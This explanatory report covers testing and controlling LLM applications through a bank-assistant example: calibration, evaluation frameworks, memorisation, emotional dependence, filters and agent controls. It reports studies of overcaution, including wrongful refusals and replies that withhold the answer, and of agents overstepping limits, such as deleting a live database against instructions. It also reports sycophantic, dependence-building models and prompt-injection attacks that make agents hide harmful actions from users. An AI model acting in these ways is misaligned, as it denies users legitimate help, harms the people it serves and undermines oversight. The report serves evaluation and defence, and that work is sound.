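Size probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, but not all of it. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, a much larger model, abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), abstention stayed nearly flat as the stated penalty grew, according to Moon's summary. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence influences whether a model abstains, so the models do have some usable sense of their own reliability. But many models seem not to compare that confidence with a number they are given.

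One workaround is to have the model state its confidence and let ordinary software apply the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to do this. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence, but only −0.04 if given with 20%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead tries to train a single model to follow any threshold in its prompt, which earlier attempts had failed to do.

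An outside threshold still needs to be calibrated on the kind of questions the application will receive. Moon adjusted a confidence signal on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, and at t = 0.75 it did worse than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". A threshold that works for the bank's questions about expenses may therefore fail on questions about parental leave.

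The incentive also comes from reward models, which are networks that score replies and are often used to train other models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of wrong answers in which only one answer expressed uncertainty. On a set of mathematics questions, four of the five scored the uncertain answer higher in fewer than 6% of cases. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that bias.

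Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad and fits single questions better than long replies. For the bank's assistant, a tester could apply the penalty to each claim separately and penalize errors about pay or leave more heavily, but nobody has shown that this works better than counting unsupported claims.

### Singapore's Starter Kit, applied to the assistant

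IMDA published version 1.0 of the Starter Kit in January 2026 as voluntary guidance. It covers confabulation, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. Its three steps are to identify the risks and set thresholds, test, and assess the results.

The bank would first list what staff use the assistant for and which errors would do harm, then set its pass marks before seeing any results. IMDA distinguishes absolute limits, for failures that are unacceptable even when rare, from comparisons with a human, a similar product or an earlier version. The bank might allow no contradicted claims about pay or leave, require support for 97% of all claims, and accept no more wrong answers than its own help desk gives. The last condition requires testing the help desk too. Few companies will have done that, and they may find more errors than they expect.

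IMDA suggests testing with 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. The bank could take 150 questions from its help-desk records, 50 each on leave, expenses and benefits, and keep the spelling mistakes. It would add 50 questions whose answers it has removed from the documents and 50 outside the assistant's scope. Specialists would write the expected answers.

Suppose the assistant refuses 12 of the 150 answerable questions and makes 600 claims in reply to the rest. The checkers find 570 claims supported (95%), 21 unsupported (3.5%) and nine contradicted (1.5%). Three of the contradicted claims are about leave. The assistant also answers 14 of the 100 questions it should have refused. It fails on both its claims about leave and its overall rate of supported claims.

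IMDA calls this output testing because it checks the application's answers without examining its internal parts. Component testing then examines those parts. IMDA compares RAG to a student in an open-book exam, who may turn to the wrong chapter or misunderstand the right one. For each of the 30 bad claims, the tester checks whether the retriever found the passage needed to answer the question. If the passage was missing in 24 cases, the bank should fix the retriever before paying for a better model.

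Recall is the share of the needed passages that the retriever found, and precision is the share of the found passages that the question needed. IMDA suggests starting with recall, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant text. To know which passages are needed, testers often generate each question from a passage. This method is unreliable when documents overlap, as the bank's two leave policies do.

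Last, the bank reads the failures and breaks them down by topic. IMDA allows the bank to change a threshold afterwards, but only with written evidence.

By the 3/n shortcut, 50 error-free answers about leave would still be compatible with an error rate as high as about 6%, so the suggested sample sizes can't rule out rare faults. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA suggests. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63%.

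Outside testers have used similar methods on real products. The testing company Resaro checked an anti-money-laundering assistant's summaries on 200 cases in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate faults such as missing values. It also worked with IMDA to test Singapore Airlines' search assistant, and published *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* to give later testers a starting method.

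### The four stages of TEVV-Athlon

NIST's draft AI 200-2 starts earlier, with deciding what to measure, and applies to many kinds of AI, including agents. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists its stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate".

For the staff assistant, the bank would first write down what it wants to know, such as whether employees can rely on the answers about leave. It would then assemble what NIST calls Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to the concepts of interest. The Events might be the claim test and a trial week with 30 employees, the Tools a claim checker and a questionnaire, and the Blocks faithfulness, refusals and trust. After running the tests, the bank would ask what conclusions the results justify. Marks suggests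 asking why the organisation chose those measurements and what it left untested.

A trial week can show things that the claim test can't, such as whether employees open the cited policy before acting on an answer. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a NIST pilot of this kind that used field testing, annotated conversations and questionnaires for the testers.

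A bank that has to start right away should probably use the Starter Kit, which comes with measures, question counts and named software. TEVV-Athlon is more useful for deciding whether a claim test measures what management wants to know. The NIST draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target. The bank's 97% would be vulnerable because padding the answers is the easiest way to reach it.

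### Tolerances and proof that the tests work

Like NIST's Profile, neither document sets a limit on wrong answers. IMDA rejects a universal baseline, but a baseline for a single use is more realistic because many companies run staff assistants that do nearly the same job. Singapore's government already has a default of 95% safe responses on a shared set of prompts for its own chatbots, and each agency can adjust that default. A group of employers could set something similar for staff assistants by measuring how often their human help desks are wrong and what those errors cost, then publishing a baseline range for each type of question.

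A shared tolerance would also need a shared way of counting claims. If five laboratories split the same 200 answers into claims and checked them with their usual tools, the share of supported claims might range from 88% to 97%. Without a fixed method for splitting claims, the same answers could pass a 95% mark at one laboratory and fail it at another.

The most important missing evidence is that good test results lead to fewer failures in service. Liang proposes a controlled comparison between teams that write acceptance tests first and teams that tune their prompts informally or test only at the end, but says it has yet to be done on real projects. A more direct study would test 20 staff assistants before release, then have specialists check 300 randomly chosen real answers from each. If 5% of the answers were wrong, this sample would estimate each assistant's error rate to within about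 2.5 percentage points. With only 20 assistants, a correlation between test scores and real errors would have to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could miss a weak relationship. The researchers would also have to log every change to the models, instructions and documents during the study, or they would be comparing test results from one version of an assistant with errors from another.

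## Memorised text, emotional dependence and uniform output

A tester can check the staff assistant's claims because each one is either right or wrong. Three other risks on NIST's list don't show up in such a check. A fluent paragraph may be copied from somebody's novel or medical record. Sympathetic replies may do no harm at first but some harm after a month of daily use. A good answer may become a problem only because a million people receive the same one. None of these risks has a generally agreed test.

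### How a test finds memorised text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. It sometimes stores a passage nearly word for word, especially one that occurs many times in the text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. Memorisation means that the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) hold the passage in some form, and extraction means that the model reproduces it. Testers measure extraction, but they can't extract everything a model has memorised, so their figures are a minimum for the amount memorised.

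The same test works for private data and for copyrighted books. Suppose the bank tunes a model on old customer chats. A tester takes 100-token passages from those chats, gives the model the first 50 tokens of each, and counts how often the model's next 50 tokens exactly match the rest of the passage.

Many testers let the model continue each passage only once, always taking the most probable token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) shows that this can miss memorised text that ordinary users would see. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, and the model gives 49 of them a probability of 99% each. For the remaining token, it gives the right one 30% and a wrong one 60%. Taking the most probable token always produces the wrong one there, so the test misses the passage. An application that samples tokens according to their probabilities reproduces the whole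 passage with probability 0.99^49 × 0.3, or about 18%.

If a passage appears with probability p per sample, it appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 18%, ten samples give a chance of about 86%. The same formula applies to repeated attacks in red teaming, but it is more dependable here because each sample is an independent draw from the same probabilities if the prompt and settings don't change.

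*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of samples needed. For a 95% chance of producing the passage at least once, that number is about 3/p, the same shortcut used for clean runs. A passage with a p of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 samples, which is too many to try by hand but easy for a script. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get p without sampling. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes this measure because a single yes-or-no trial is too brittle.

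### How long a match has to be

A short match may be a coincidence, so researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. A recent dispute shows how much depends on this convention.

The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Its main measure counted any run of five matching words. The researchers also generated 100 replies for each excerpt, so they searched about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Their prompts included plot summaries that often repeated phrases from the book. They removed overlaps of five words or more, but Cooper argues that the prompts could still leak the text. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words in a row, are real extraction.

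Cooper has helped design competing measures and so is not neutral. But researchers could easily test the objection by running the same procedure on a book written after the model's training ended. If "coverage" of that book were 40%, a large part of the 85% would be due to chance. The original paper has no such control.

The 50-token rule suits novels better than private data. A phone number or a diagnosis is much shorter, and one correct phone number next to the right name is already a leak. To test for leaks of short records, a developer can plant invented records in the training data and check whether the model reproduces them more often than similar records left out of the training data.

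### What the controls achieve

Large models can memorise whole books. Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel verbatim from Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) later reported the extraction of long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models, which shows that their safeguards were not enough. Neither result settles a copyright case, because courts may also ask whether the copy could replace the original in the market, which an extraction rate doesn't measure.

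Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text before training. This lowers p, the chance that a single sample reproduces a given passage, but slightly altered copies can survive, and a famous novel may remain in the data as thousands of separate quotations. If deduplication cut p from 1% to 0.1%, a test with one sample per passage would show a tenfold improvement, but someone who tried 1,000 times would still have a 63% chance of getting the passage.

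An output check compares each reply with an index of protected text and blocks long matches. It takes few resources and can stop plain copying. A check for exact matches misses a reply that changes a word in every line, and no check can recognise text that isn't in its index. The memorised text also stays in the model's weights, so the check gives no protection once somebody can run the model without it.

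### Following people over time

Emotional dependence is a change in the user, so a tester can't find it by reading the chatbot's replies. One plausible cause is that developers often train models by rewarding the replies people prefer in a brief exchange, and people tend to like warmth and agreement. Over several weeks, the same warmth might lead a person to want the chatbot more without benefiting more from it.

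*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups, each using one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) for one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and averaged 5.32 minutes. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

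People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and saw less of other people. However, participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may simply chat more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant had a chatbot, so the decrease could be due to the season rather than the chatbot.

The comparisons between randomly assigned versions are also hard to interpret. With daily use held constant, both voice versions were associated with less emotional dependence than text. But the version also affected how long people used it, with 6.16 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.35 for text. Controlling for daily use therefore loses some of the benefit of randomisation.

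Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the suspected cause, a model's relationship-seeking behaviour. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which meant joking, confiding and claiming feelings. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

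On 100-point scales, the relationship-seeking versions raised both people's sadness at the end of conversations and their intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. Their lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4 as the novelty wore off. They brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. The effect on intentions was too small to detect after a single conversation, so a short test would have missed it.

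### Using a chatbot against not using one

The trials above mostly compare one chatbot with another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) instead compared Replika, a companion chatbot, with word games. Its 183 participants spent at least ten minutes a day on one or the other for three weeks, and the study found no significant overall effect on social health. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect.

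A later trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one, and people met others in person more often. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to the AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the effect doesn't seem to require treating it as a friend.

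The results warrant caution because participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the other group. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the most dependent users. Heavy daily users gained no more from the break than light users, which somewhat weakens the case for treating Fang and colleagues' correlation as proof that more minutes of use cause more loneliness.

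What the chatbot says also matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a model that always took their side rated their real social contacts at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with a neutral model, but spent no less time with other people. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 981 people in the OpenAI trial and found that preferences had moved from people towards AI, but only where conversations were personal.

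Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them about a year later. It links sustained companionship to lower well-being, but without random assignment it can't show which came first.

Some designs therefore cause dependence, though the average effects over a few weeks are small. The average can be small even if a few people are seriously harmed, and trials that recruit from the general public are poorly suited to finding such cases.

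### What simulated conversations can replace

Developers cannot run a month-long trial before every release, so OpenAI uses a quicker test in which another model grades replies for signs that they encourage unhealthy attachment. In October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests.

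OpenAI describes its deliberately difficult test conversations as close to a worst case, often very long and seeded with bad replies from earlier models. The failure rate on them is a poor guide to ordinary use, which the company assesses from live traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of emotional dependence.

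Simulations are good for checking whether a new version claims to miss the user or discourages them from seeing friends, but they can't show whether anyone becomes lonelier, because simulated users don't have real friendships.

Even the simulated user's next message may be unrealistic. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated and real replies at the same point in a conversation. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after the assistant challenged their view and 8.2% after it agreed. One simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, while three others came close to real users on this measure. Because simulators vary, a tester should compare a simulator with real transcripts before relying on it.

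Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that making models less intimate is a simple control. People came to like the less intimate versions more over the month. The difficulty is commercial, because when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the one that agreed with them.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that providers must assess safety before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments will be more useful if providers have a common way of measuring dependence.

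### Measuring uniform output

Models may give similar answers because they learn from similar data, or from each other's output, though the exact causes are unclear. To measure the similarity, a tester uses an embedding model, a program that turns each reply into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

a·b / (|a| |b|)

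It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between pairs of one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

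Those numbers mean little without something to compare them with. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas:

| Pairs of replies | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
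| Same prompt, any ideas | Above 0.8 for most prompts | 61% |

(The 61% comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a setting meant to increase variety.) Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same format. There is still a real effect, because ordinary pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

Counting ideas is easier to interpret. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river. Two users who each picked one of those models at random would both get a river about 65% of the time. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody has measured how varied people's own answers to these prompts are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but abandoned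 it because they suspected most of the "human" answers came from language models.

Rewording the prompt helps somewhat. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that could be sorted by idea. But more replies became impossible to sort, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good. Asking several models is a less reliable remedy than it sounds, because their answers overlap too.

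### When uniformity is a harm

Every customer who asks about the overdraft fee should get the same answer. Uniform output is harmful when people need variety, as in a brainstorm, and the model offers less than they would have produced themselves. Identifying that harm requires a human baseline, which is missing.

Uniform output also does harm by making mistakes coincide. Suppose five lenders use models that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all five lenders reject one good applicant in 100,000. If the lenders use the same model, and it gives an applicant the same result at every lender, all five reject one in ten. Each lender's test shows a 10% error rate in both cases, so no lender can detect the difference from its own test.

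### Why the three lack standards

Of the three risks, memorisation is probably the closest to having a standard, because the mathematics is settled and researchers already use the same rule about passage length. The main obstacle is that developers keep their training data secret. Outsiders can only guess at likely passages, usually from famous books, so they can prove that a model memorises text but can't estimate how much. A useful standard would require the developer, or an auditor with access, to test a random sample of the training data. It would specify the number of samples, how to treat near matches, and a control using text the model has never seen. It would also need a separate rule for short private records.

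Emotional dependence takes so long to test that a month-long trial, like an uplift study, can end after the model has been replaced. The trial also has to be large, because a simple comparison needs about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's starting scores can cut that to a few hundred. A standard could fix the questionnaires, the comparison group and the length of follow-up, and require a new trial only after a major change in how the model behaves. The most valuable research would test whether a quick, cheap test can predict the results of a long trial. One such study could score Kirk and colleagues' five versions in simulated conversations and check whether the scores match the attachment that people developed.

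Data on uniform output are easy to collect, since anyone can send the same prompts to many models. The harm is harder to see because it exists only across a population, and no single company is responsible for it. Researchers first need to know how varied people's answers are without AI. They could pay several hundred people to answer the same prompts in a supervised room with no internet access, then count ideas the same way for people and models. For decisions such as lending, researchers would need several companies to run their systems on the same test applicants and share the individual results, so that they could count how many applicants every system rejects.

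## Filters, refusals and limits on agents

Tests show the bank how its chatbot fails, but they don't stop it from failing. Most applications use several controls at once, because each one misses some failures.

### One request and five layers

A customer writes, "Someone stole my card. How could they use it without the PIN?" The question is harmless, but it looks a lot like a request for help with card fraud.

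When a customer sends a question to a bank's chatbot, an input filter, usually a smaller model trained for the job, scores the question before the main model answers. If the question passes, the main model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down requests that seem harmful. An output filter then scores the reply and can block a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. If the chatbot tries to freeze the customer's card, the bank's own software checks whether it has permission. If the customer wants a new card sent to a new address, a member of staff may have to approve the change.

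| Layer | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Recognisably harmful requests | Running costs, a short delay, blocked customers |
| Refusal learned in training | Harmful requests that the model recognises in context | Wrongful refusals, which only the developer can train away |
| Output filter | Harmful replies, whatever the request looked like | Slower replies, because the filter reads them first |
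| Limits on tools | Actions outside a permitted set, even if the model attempts them | Tasks that the agent can no longer do |
| Human approval | Consequential actions that look wrong to a person | Staff time and waiting |

The first three layers all depend on a model's judgement. If each misses 10% of harmful requests, and the misses are independent, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. The misses probably aren't independent, since a request that misleads one model is more likely to mislead another. Wrongful refusals add up more reliably. If each layer blocks a different 1% of harmless requests, together they block 3%.

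### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

A filter scores each request and flags those that score above a threshold. Its catch rate is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. (These correspond to a benchmark grader's sensitivity and one minus its specificity.) Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a filter that flags every request has a catch rate of 100%, so the catch rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate.

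When harmful requests are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if it catches most harmful requests and flags few harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

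| Harmful requests | False-alarm rate | Flags per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,095 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 195 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 19,400 | 49% |

Raising the catch rate would hardly help, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, 99% of its flags would still be wrong. This problem is easy to miss in a supplier's test. If half the test requests are harmful, 99% of the same filter's flags will be correct.

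Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the bank does with flagged requests. Blocking them all turns away 1% of honest customers, which may be tolerable. If a person reviews each flag for two minutes, the work takes about 336 hours per million requests, and the reviewer sees roughly 105 false alarms for every real case. With that many false alarms, suspending every flagged account would be indefensible.

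A second filter is a cheaper way to sort the flags. If it has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, it keeps the flags on about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so almost half of the remaining flags are correct. It also misses five harmful requests that the first filter caught. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter built for this kind of sorting, which reports a category and a confidence score with each verdict. An application can then block a confident flag for cyber-abuse at once and send a doubtful one about regulated advice to a stronger filter or a person.

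### Wrongful refusals

Measured rates of wrongful refusal depend heavily on the test set. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent six production models thousands of prompts from public test sets. The models refused about 0.4–2.8% of prompts from older sets of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and 15–45% from a newer set, FalseReject. Neither range predicts how often the bank's customers will be wrongly refused, because the prompts were chosen to provoke wrongful refusals. The low rates on the older sets also suggest that those sets are now too easy to be very informative.

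For one of the models, about half the refusals came from the provider's input filter. Retraining the main model would not have removed these, so testers should log which layer produced each refusal.

A low refusal rate isn't a virtue in itself, and a high one can conceal very different behaviour. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models 200 biological sequences to screen for danger, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Some models often refused to look at them at all:

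| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same number of total refusals, but Sonnet 5 refused twice as many harmless sequences and fewer suspicious ones. Even refusing the toxin stand-ins was a failure in this task, because a screener that refuses to screen a dangerous sequence can't report it.

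*RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates misrank models on biological research prompts. Besides its 141 main prompts, it includes 15 that a model ought to refuse, and it sent each of these to 19 models five times. That control is worth copying, but 15 prompts are too few to show much about a single model, since one that refuses them all might still answer up to 18% of similar requests.

Testers also disagree about what a refusal is. *RefusalBench* searches the start of each reply to its 15 clear-cut prompts for refusal phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also had human raters count replies that look helpful but withhold the main information, or that dwell on risks instead of answering. By that rule, the customer with the stolen card who gets a paragraph on the seriousness of fraud has been refused, although a phrase search would count the reply as an answer.

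Sometimes the dispute is about ethics rather than measurement. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even where the request raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this often didn't change their answer. Pattison and Manuali call this a failure of moral reasoning. The bank may prefer it, because its chatbot has only the customer's word that a rule is absurd, and if it accepts good excuses it will also accept invented ones. Anyone reporting a test of wrongful refusals therefore has to state who decided that each refusal was wrong.

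### Why agents follow strangers' instructions

A wrongful refusal wastes a customer's time. An agent that reads a stranger's text and acts on it can lose the customer's money.

The cause is that the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the list of transactions all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts and train models to give less authority to outside text, but this learned behaviour sometimes fails. Database software had a similar weakness when programs pasted customers' input into commands. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the input through separate channels, so that the database never treats the input as a command. An ordinary language model has no separate channel for input.

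A filter can't fully make up for this, because an injected instruction may be an ordinary sentence. For example, "Send the refund to the account below" is a legitimate request in a customer's message but an attack when it appears in the reference field of a stranger's payment.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the testing company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used office tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, an agent checking a user's inbox marked an urgent contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary, so the user would have seen a normal list of emails.

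Every model failed sometimes. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not much more resistant. Even a 0.5% rate is a concern for a bank, because strangers can send many one-penny payments. If attempts were independent, 100 of them at that rate would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Successes also continued at a steady rate throughout the competition, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

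The rates are hard to apply to real use, and they are biased in both directions. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is seldom true of real attackers. Most models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. On the other hand, an attack that did harm but left a visible trace usually didn't count. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging, and the rest count as failures. Of the 67,634 submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded.

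The models are from 2025, but the competition continues. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a new contest that targets finished agent products, which are closer to what a bank would buy.

### Tasks completed and unwanted actions taken

An agent that does nothing passes every prompt injection test, so a tester needs to measure, in the same runs, both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did anything it shouldn't have.

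Task completion and unwanted actions have to be matched run by run. If an agent completes 93% of its tasks and takes an unwanted action in 4% of runs, the share of runs that went entirely well could be anything from 89% to 93%, depending on how many runs had both a completed task and an unwanted action. Concealed attacks produce runs with both, and the customer, who sees a finished task, has no reason to complain.

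Recent studies mostly measure either attacks on agents or how agents perform without attackers. The competition scored attacks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured completed tasks and broken rules, without any attackers. Part of the study used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests for an airline. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, which would be a serious problem for a bank. A language model judged the violations, so its errors also affect the counts.

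### Accuracy has risen faster than consistency

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who asked NIST to require repeated runs, published a study of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task in τ-bench and GAIA five times. GAIA is a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for general assistants. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail on purpose.

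For each task they take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and then average over the tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The formula separates the two imaginary models that each scored 70% on a benchmark. Model A, which always got the same questions right, has a consistency of 1, while Model B, with a 70% chance on every question, has 0.16 over many runs. (With only five runs, the score flatters erratic agents a little. One that succeeded on the toss of a coin would average 0.2 instead of 0.)

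As in the researchers' comment to NIST, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when only the wording of the request changed. Agents' stated confidence now matches their success rate better on average, but on GAIA it hasn't become noticeably better at separating the tasks they will get right from those they won't.

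Whether an agent's success rate is good enough depends on whether someone checks its work. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task on each run will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed all five times only 33% of the time. One success is usually enough for a programmer who can check the output and rerun the agent, but a bank that lets the agent issue refunds unattended needs it to succeed every time.

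Better models would solve this problem at the limit, because high enough accuracy makes an agent consistent. An agent with a 99% chance of success at every task has a consistency of about 0.96. But at 10,000 refunds a day it would still make about 100 mistakes, and nobody would know in advance which ones. The study's limits are a more serious objection to its findings than the prospect of better models. It used two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each, and τ-bench had only 26 tasks left after faulty ones were removed.

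### Controls that do not depend on the model's judgement

Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and a shopping agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In both cases, the limit seems to have depended on the agent complying with it. A limit is much stronger when other software enforces it.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. A chatbot that explains fees needs no access to accounts, while one that looks up transactions needs to read only the logged-in customer's account. The bank's database should enforce this through the customer's own login, so that a request for somebody else's balance fails whatever the model has read. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends least privilege and a list of permitted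 network addresses, with all other traffic blocked where possible. (The NSA and CISA are the US agencies for signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity.) It also says organisations should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings, such as a permission left open by accident.

Separating untrusted content tackles injection more directly. In one design, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools and can pass on only values in a fixed form, such as a date or an amount. A second model plans the actions and never receives the text. An instruction in the reference field therefore cannot reach the model that can move money. The design protects the choice of action, but a false amount still gets through. It also rules out useful jobs such as "read this letter and do what it asks". Dziemian and colleagues warn that determined attackers have continued to get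 past proposed defences, including some with a reported 0% attack success rate. The bank should have people attack the finished system before trusting it.

For actions that are hard to undo, the bank can require a person's confirmation. The payment system, not the agent, should request it and show the recipient and amount from its own records. A summary written by the agent is no protection if the agent has followed a concealed instruction.

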